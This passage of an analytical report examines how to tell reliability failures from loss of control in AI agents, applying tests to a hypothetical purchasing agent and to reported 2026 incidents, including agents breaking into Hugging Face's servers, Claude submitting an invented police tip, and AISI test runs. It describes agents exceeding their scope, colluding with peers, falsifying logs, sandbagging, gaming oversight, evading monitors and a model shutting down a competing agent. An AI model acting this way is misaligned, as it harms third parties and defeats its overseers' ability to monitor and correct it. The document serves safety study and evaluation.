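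Bias still differs from an ordinary accuracy problem, because the tool can be biased while predicting the employer's past choices very accurately. A single ranking may look reasonable until someone compares results for men and women. People also have to decide what would count as fair. Großmann mentions researchers who removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" from a language system but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which required them to judge which associations were harmful. Social bias therefore fits best outside loss of control, with its own measure alongside accuracy.

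Sycophancy can make the pattern test err in the opposite direction. Suppose a machine takes 30-millimetre bearings. One mechanic suggests 25 millimetres, another suggests 35, and the agent agrees with both. Its average answer is correct and its incoherence is 1, so it looks like a hot mess, even though each error follows directly from what the user suggested.

Sycophancy belongs with reliability failures, even if its cause is misalignment. An agent that gives a mechanic a wrong but agreeable answer has not exceeded its permissions or become harder to stop. The UN panel classes sycophancy as an alignment risk, which makes sense if training rewarded answers that people liked over correct ones. A firm can test for sycophancy by asking the same question several times, with a different opinion attached each time.

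In reward hacking, a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to encourage. Whether this is a control failure depends on whether the system exceeded its authority. A coding agent that writes a program to pass the tests without solving the problem may have used only the permissions it had, in which case this is a reliability failure. If the agent changes the tests after its user has told it to leave them alone, this is a control failure because it has acted without authority.

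Hägele and colleagues further divide statistical bias into the part that comes from a model departing from its training objective and the part that comes from the objective departing from what people wanted. They worry that where developers have specified the objective badly, the second part would come to dominate as models become more capable. Such a system could pursue the wrong objective with perfect consistency, so making it more reliable in that sense would not help.

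Prompt injection can make an agent pursue someone else's goal. Suppose hidden text on a supplier's website causes the purchasing agent to send the firm's card details to a stranger. The agent has clearly acted outside its authorised scope, and its behaviour is consistently directed at a goal, but the goal is the attacker's. The cause test does not classify this case well. Stix and colleagues note that hostile inputs might produce either misalignment or a pure malfunction, but do not go into detail. The scope test classifies it more easily, as an unauthorised action to be remedied mainly through security. Filtering out the attacks is difficult. Großmann cites a study in which systems for detecting prompt injection did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate an agent's context.

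### Which tests work from records alone?

Only the cause test requires knowledge of a system's inner aims. Investigators can measure the pattern of errors without it, but they need many repeated runs, and inferring misalignment from a consistent error still requires a judgment about the system's aims. They can apply the scope test to a single incident if they have written limits and a log. They can usually estimate the harm from records too, but harm indicates how urgent a failure is, not which category it belongs to.

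The stopping test can also rely on records if somebody tried to intervene. If nobody did, the firm needs a drill. Eurasia Review adds that the records should come from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions, and that the supervised AI should not be able to change them. For the repair firm, that means checking with the card company and the suppliers before believing the agent.

When investigators have only records, the most workable approach is to check first whether the action was permitted and then whether people could stop it in time. Some failures, such as the accidental double order, will need both labels. Investigators can wait to determine the cause until they have to choose a remedy.

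| Test | Variant A: wrong part | Variant B: split order | Variant C: orders after suspension | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised scope | Reliability | Control | Control | Written limits and a log |
| Cause | Probably reliability | Undecided | Undecided | The system's aims |
| Ability to stop it | Reliability | Boundary violation, but the firm can still stop the agent | Control failure, unless another way of stopping it works in time | Independent records or a drill |
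| Severity and persistence | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation | An estimate of the harm |
| Pattern of errors | Depends on repeated runs | No error in the parts | Depends on repeated runs | Many runs and a fixed target |

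## Why does a good reliability score not show that a system is under control?

Researchers measure reliability by giving a system tasks like those it will face in use and counting how often it succeeds. They assess the risk of losing control by asking what the system could do, what it tends to do, and what its environment allows. A system can therefore get a good reliability score before anyone has assessed that risk. A low measured error rate also depends on assumptions that are more likely to fail when an agent breaks rules than when it makes ordinary mistakes.

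### What a reliability score measures

The simplest measure of reliability is an error rate. Testers collect representative tasks, decide what counts as a correct result, and count the failures. One example is the 19% of answers that were potentially harmful in the medical test that Bengio and colleagues cite. Another is a hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain invented content. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the work of checking for them.

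A single error rate doesn't show how an agent fails. Suppose two purchasing agents each get one order in ten wrong. If one always fails on the same kind of bearing, the firm can send those orders to a person, but if the other fails on different orders each day, somebody has to check every order it places. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore measure four things besides accuracy, all taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The table applies these measures to the agent that split an 800-pound order to avoid asking the manager.

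| Dimension | What the testers do | How the order-splitting agent would score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and compare the outcomes, actions and costs | High, if it splits the order every time |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, change data formats and make tools fail | High, if the right bearings still arrive |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is and compare this with the results | High, if it is confident and the parts are right |
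| Safety | Have another model check the log against a list of constraints and rate any violation | Low only if the list includes the approval rule |

For consistency of outcomes they use this formula, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its users know what to expect. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current results, reports that four outside readers spotted a mistake in an earlier version of the formula, which gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed.

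The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

The agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Two agents both scored 0.76 for reliability, although one had 28% accuracy and the other 47%. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most models still performed well when tools broke, but many did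 worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score and report it separately, because an average would hide rare, severe failures. Even the safety score can look reassuring, since it multiplies how often an agent violates a constraint by how serious the violations are. The agent with the second-highest reliability score violated a constraint in about 6% of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 out of 1, and its safety score was still 0.97.

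The score also depends on which constraints are listed. For the airline tasks, the list covers unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and agents that give in to a customer's pleas or threats. An agent that evades its employer's rule without pressure from a customer might not violate any of these constraints. None of the twelve metrics tests whether an agent stops when told to, so the purchasing agent that kept ordering after its suspension could get full marks.

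Rabanser and colleagues exclude alignment and deliberate attacks from their study, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and any failure spoils the task, it will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

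| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never catches its own mistakes. An agent will do better if it checks its work and may do worse if it builds on an early mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, that high-stakes autonomous work must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before unreliability stops mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

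The same arithmetic applies to breaking rules. An agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding its authority at each step has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 steps. The firm can accept an average rate of wrong orders because it can budget for returns. An average is much less useful for failures that nobody can reverse, because a single one may be enough to cause lasting harm.

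### When tests do not resemble use

Suppose the firm runs its agent 3,000 times and sees no violations. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation.

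The calculation is sound only if the test runs resemble real use, and they may not, even when the agent doesn't know it is being tested. Suppose one request in 200 comes to more than 500 pounds. Of 3,000 representative runs, about 15 would give the agent any reason to split an order. A clean record in 15 runs is compatible with an agent that splits as many as 18% of its large orders. Such an agent would split orders in under 0.1% of all requests, but that rate would rise if the firm started buying more expensive parts. To test control, a tester would do better to write 3,000 requests in which the rule and the task conflict, though these would be a poor sample for measuring ordinary accuracy.

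Agents can also get a good score by taking an unauthorised shortcut instead of doing the task. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA tests, they found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. They blocked such sites and removed another copy of the answers from a folder the agent could open. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all five models it checked tried to cheat, which AISI defines as breaking a stated rule or going outside what the task allows to take a shortcut. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

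The harder problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The clues can be trivial; for example, the file paths in the Princeton researchers' GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name until the team fixed this.

Suppose the purchasing agent follows the rules whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 300 of the 3,000 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If it recognises every test, the clean record sets no limit. The tester would see the same 3,000 clean runs in each case and would not know which calculation to use.

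Ordinary errors depend less on whether an agent notices that it is being tested. An agent that misreads part numbers might take more care during a test, but it can't simply decide to read them correctly. An agent that knows the approval rule and sometimes ignores it could behave quite differently when it expects someone to check. So the same clean record is better evidence that an agent won't order the wrong bearings than that it won't split orders to avoid approval.

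How much current models do this is uncertain. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence leaned against models up to mid-2025 having situational awareness. This is a broader ability to use knowledge of oneself and one's circumstances, and it includes telling a test from real use. Some apparent successes may have come from memorising public benchmarks. But they found this judgement more sensitive to scoring choices than any other they made.

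Newer evidence points the other way. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, found examples of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, and of "oversight gaming", or reasoning about how people are evaluating or monitoring it and acting in ways that can undermine the assessment. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports these findings along with OpenAI's caution that they do not mean the model routinely deceives its users. The examples show that the behaviour exists, but a tester would need to know how often it occurs to correct the 0.1% figure.

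### When errors fall where nobody looks

Firms often accept an imperfect AI agent because a person or another program checks its work. If a purchasing agent gets 1% of orders wrong and a reviewer misses 5% of those errors, one order in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005) will be wrong and get through. This calculation assumes that the agent's errors don't depend on where the reviewer looks.

Suppose 1% of orders contain errors, and the reviewer reads every order carefully except the smallest 5%, which she approves unread. If the errors are spread evenly, she misses 5% of them, or about 0.05% of all orders. If half of the errors are in the unread orders, about 0.5% of all orders get through with errors, ten times as many. If all the errors are in the unread orders, the full 1% gets through.

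This can happen without any scheming. Small orders may go to obscure suppliers whose badly written catalogues confuse the agent, and nobody may think those orders worth checking. But an agent that splits orders because small ones avoid scrutiny would produce the same pattern more consistently. A reviewer's miss rate on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how often she would miss something an agent was trying to get past her.

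The reviewer is now often another AI model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, so one monitor may have to guard against both kinds of risk. The monitor can look at an agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes down before acting, or both. AISI calls the extent to which monitoring works "monitorability".

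*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's pre-release tests of models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the main results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing out any working. They are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. When researchers told them to escape from a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach), they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

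The researchers asked the models to evade monitors, so the tests measured their ability to do so, not how often they do it unprompted. Escape attempts succeeded most often where the simulated sandbox was weakest, and the monitor caught nearly all of those that required the most complicated actions.

Other tests show the same trend. In early 2026, an OpenAI-led study measured how often 13 models could change their written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15% of the time, according to Shivam in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as Financial Express reports. If the firm had estimated its monitor's miss rate on the older model, it would have to measure that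 rate again for the new one.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Assessments of loss of control usually cover capability, propensity and opportunity separately, the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out. To test capability, the firm would ask the purchasing agent to get a large order past the card system. To test propensity, it would give the agent a large order without mentioning evasion and watch what the agent does. To assess opportunity, it would list the agent's passwords and check whether the card system adds up related orders, which requires no test of the model.

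The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues is mostly about capability, because there has been less research on propensity. They rated the evidence from 19 studies on eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself). For each pairing of a study with a property, three of the reviewers separately judged whether the study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

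If a study failed badly on any of the three, they called its evidence "speculative". If it mostly raised cautions, they rated the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible and situational awareness weakly implausible. They rated autonomous replication speculative because one study found evidence for it and one found evidence against it. Overall, they describe the evidence on loss of control as "weakly plausible".

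Uuk and colleagues found no study with strong evidence that its results would carry over to real use. This finding describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. In one study they cite for self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where only a harmful act would preserve the model's goal. A model that chose the act may have been protecting itself, or it may just have been solving the immediate problem. In another study, models trained on a series of increasingly easy-to-cheat tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

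The selection could also mislead, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and studies with striking results tend to be more influential. They argue that this makes their cautious verdict more credible, because even a selection skewed towards alarming results did not support a stronger verdict.

They also argue that regulators should not demand the same quality of evidence for loss of control as for simpler risks. Researchers can count wrong answers in ordinary use, but they can't responsibly let a model try to copy itself across the internet to see whether it succeeds. That seems right, but if the evidence would be weak whether or not the risk is serious, regulators can't infer much from its weakness about how serious the risk is, and they have to rely more on theoretical arguments.

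Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to combine such signs into one number. They score each model on three factors and multiply the results:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

The three factors are multiplied, so a model gets a high overall score only if all three are high. A model with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 would get 0.06 overall. The factors are divided into 13 aspects, which Huang and colleagues measured with 29 tasks on 13 models. For example, motive includes sycophancy and power-seeking, and evasion includes deception and sandbagging.

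They then checked the score against 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the aim and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not notice. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so differences in the score account for about 70% of the variation between models. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

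Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. In the Qwen family, reasoning before answering increased both a model's capability and its misaligned motives.

It is less clear what the correlation means outside the simulations. Huang and colleagues built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, so some agreement between the parts and the whole was to be expected. Their third factor is also narrower than opportunity, because it covers a model's skill at avoiding a monitor but not the passwords, money and equipment that people give it. Two firms that give the same model different resources could therefore face very different risks, even though its score is the same.

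Accuracy and consistency are not among the three factors. The closest measure is autonomy, the ability to keep working towards a goal without help, which counts towards harm-enabling capability. A more reliable agent would probably score higher on autonomy, which would raise its loss-of-control score unless another factor fell.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

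NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain also said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Giving up is a reliability failure, so the model had improved in reliability even though it fell short on control.

The two results may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. When the purchasing agent reaches its spending limit, its user may call it lazy for stopping, and a test that rewards only finished tasks will score it higher if it finds a way to finish the order.

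The decision shows that alignment tests can lead a developer to stop a release even when the model has become better at finishing its work. It does not show how demanding those tests are, because "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify the bar. The fault was also partly one of reliability. A model that misreports its work gives its user false information, whatever the reason, and an ordinary accuracy check might catch some of those reports.

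### What changes as models improve

The evidence suggests that reliability is improving slowly and unevenly. Newer models are more accurate, better calibrated and less likely to break the constraints in the Princeton tests. Consistency has hardly improved, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. This fits the finding by Hägele and colleagues that errors vary more as models reason for longer.

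Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. They therefore don't expect reliability to follow a straight line through their early results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later releases may be more reliable.

The three parts of loss-of-control risk do not follow the same trend. Capability is rising, as is the ability to get past monitors, but propensity has no such clear trend. In AISI's cheating tests, more capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute thinks training methods have a large influence, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Opportunity depends on how much access people give their agents, which no test of a model can measure.

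The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much a model's measured propensity for misalignment depends on the test. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, it produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested whether the same two models, placed in simulated cyber environments, would attack outside targets that were not part of the assignment. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-6 Astra often recognised the scope of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond it.

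Both results can be true. The coding tasks resemble everyday work, in which a model rarely gains anything by exceeding its authority, while AISI designed its test to tempt the model to do so. The attacks became much rarer when the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that anything not on a list was out of scope. This suggests that part of the problem was how the model interpreted an unstated limit, which a clearer instruction can fix.

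Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In controlled tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, its model Claude Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August assessment in October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low. To the extent that a low rating depends on what a model cannot yet do, it becomes less secure as models become more capable, even if they also make fewer mistakes.

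## Where do the incidents of 2025 and 2026 belong?

In 2026 several AI developers and Britain's AISI published detailed accounts of agents that took unauthorised actions on other people's systems. Most of the agents were being tested, often with some safeguards switched off, so the accounts are poor evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. But they contain enough detail to apply the competing definitions to real events.

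### Errors in an investigation of AI agents

In July and August 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

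One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers found both errors and got somewhat better work by changing their instructions, but they expect that other errors remain. They mainly lost time and some confidence in their findings.

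These are ordinary reliability failures, like the legal briefs Bengio and colleagues mention, which cited nonexistent precedents. The agents did their assigned work badly, using the access they had been given.

Other errors were harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often described the attacking agents too charitably. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying to protect other agents, but could not rule it out. A human reader could correct the summary whether or not the model had lied, but would need to find the cause of the error to know whether to trust the next one.

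### Forms that Claude should not have submitted

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that was restricted or cost money, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

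Two of the cases show how much the causes could differ. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model broke an explicit limit by mistake, much like the purchasing agent that accidentally sends its order twice. In the other case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error. Claude Mythos Preview then ran commands on the university's server to finish its calculations, which an accuracy test would have counted as a success.

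The best-known case falls on the border between the two categories. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model sent the police a tip claiming the sender remembered someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect.

The tip was invented, which makes it look like a hallucination. It is less clear whether sending it was also unauthorised, because the instructions barred the model from logging in or sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic now counts the tip among the forms Claude should not have submitted. That is reasonable, but it also illustrates Großmann's worry that people work out what they intended after the event. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive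 anyone, though it may revise that view.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On the day of the report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

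### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

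From 8 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys, copied some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR found that the agents had already worked out the hidden data by a route the test did not allow. They believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and disqualify them, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. The attack therefore depended partly on this mistaken belief. OpenAI's own account puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions.

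OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it did not need to be stopped.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut it down and made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

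Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own network. The next day, OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion and began stopping the tests. It halted all use and training of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

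OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The harm to Hugging Face was the exposure of private data, code and keys.

### Loss of control, or persistence in a badly contained test?

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, treats the attack as a loss-of-control incident. It places the attack, and other incidents reported by Anthropic and AISI, at Level 2 of the institute's scale of loss-of-control risk. Its reasons include deception, scheming and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

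Operational control failed by Eurasia Review's test of timely intervention. OpenAI repaired the first breach but lost track of its agents again within days. During the attack, it did not know what the agents were doing, so it could not direct or stop them. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and the victim shut out the rest.

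The other reading is that the agents were merely persistent and the test was badly contained. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models had been completing a task and may not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI's analysis offers some quantitative support for this reading. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product, and the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

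METR's findings, published a month after Fortune's article, make the mildest version of this view hard to maintain. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of the agent's actions, although the ones METR found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

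Training had also encouraged the research model's persistence. OpenAI found that it had sometimes earned rewards in training for going outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

The two readings are mostly compatible, since one is about why the agents acted and the other is about whether anyone could stop them. The evidence fits a temporary loss of control over agents that were trying to pass a test and had no evident wish to escape supervision permanently. In METR's examples of how the remaining agents responded when Hugging Face locked them out, one considered whether it could make a new key, another waited for the service to recover, and a third told the others that a key had stopped working. This looks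 more like persistence than defiance, though the difference would have been little comfort to Hugging Face.

### Ten of AISI's 122 test runs

AISI had a similar problem in the same month, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 122 runs, seven models had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

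In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and some of those agents later found and used what it had left behind.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases it was avoided narrowly and only because people were vigilant.

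Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (about 3%). These percentages apply to one unusual exercise, and the runs were not independent because some agents built on the work of others.

The agents in ExploitGym were told to use only the specified weakness, but it is harder to say which rule AISI's agents broke. AISI had allowed internet access and had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the person never wanted.

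AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its targets were real. The same question arose at Anthropic, which began reviewing transcripts of its own cyber tests on 23 July. In July it reported that three Claude models had been involved in incidents going back to April. Its later assessment identified two recurring problems: "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that Claude was on the real internet.

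The model misread the evidence, which sounds like a reliability failure, but the mistake was convenient because it allowed the model to carry on. An agent that wrongly decides it is in a simulation has made a factual error and also removed its main reason to hold back. Better accuracy on ordinary questions might not prevent this kind of mistake.

### Noticing took longer than stopping

In each of these cases, people found it much easier to stop the agents than to find out what they were doing.

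| Incident | First known action | Who noticed, and when | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tests | April | Anthropic, 23 July | It stopped all cyber tests the same day |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 20 July |
| Police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | There was nothing left to stop |
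| AISI's cyber tests | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | It ended all runs within about an hour |

A shutdown drill would probably have succeeded in all four cases, but it would have missed the weakness, which was that nobody was watching the agents closely enough to know when to shut them down. These agents mostly made no effort to hide from their developers, so the delays could be longer with agents that tried to hide.

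### How the definitions classify them

The table classifies the incidents using the scope test and three published definitions. The classifications are interpretations of those definitions, not official findings.

| Incident | Did the agent break a stated limit? | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | EU Code of Practice | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in METR's analysis | No | Reliability | Not loss of control | Deviation at most |
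| Form submitted by mistake | Yes | Reliability | Too minor | Deviation |
| False police tip | Unclear | Reliability | Too minor | Deviation |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Reliability | Arguably loss of control | Deviation, on the damage reported |
| AISI's cyber tests | Unclear in some runs | Reliability | Doubtful | Deviation |

Under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, everything in the table counts as a reliability problem, from a faulty draft chart to an intrusion into 41 servers. They wrote before these incidents, and the server intrusion might well change their view of what current systems can do. It would still count as a reliability problem, though, because OpenAI regained control.

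For more than a week, OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents, and under the EU Code it does not matter that the company later regained control. It is less clear whether the risk was large enough to be systemic. Hugging Face hosts models and data for many other organisations, so a worse breach could have spread, but this one apparently did not. The AISI incident is a weaker example of both loss of control and systemic risk, because AISI stopped the agents quickly once it looked and the most serious attempts failed.

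The reported damage appears far below Stix and colleagues' threshold for a bounded loss of control. But "deviation" is an awkward word for the Hugging Face attack, which was not easy to contain. OpenAI's first attempt to contain it lasted about a day. Stix and colleagues' scale also makes an incident's category depend on luck. AISI's incident might have become a bounded loss of control if the maintainer had approved the malicious code and it had spread widely, even though the agent's behavior up to that point would have been the same.

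The column for stated limits separates the cases best, but two of its five answers are unclear. In both cases, the people running the test had not written down a limit that seemed obvious afterwards.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The accounts so far come mostly from organisations that examined their own tests. The AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory looks for incidents in ordinary use. It counted more than 300 in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor.

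The method comes from *Scheming in the wild*, in which Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched public posts for signs of scheming. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), a blog post about the paper, outlines four stages:

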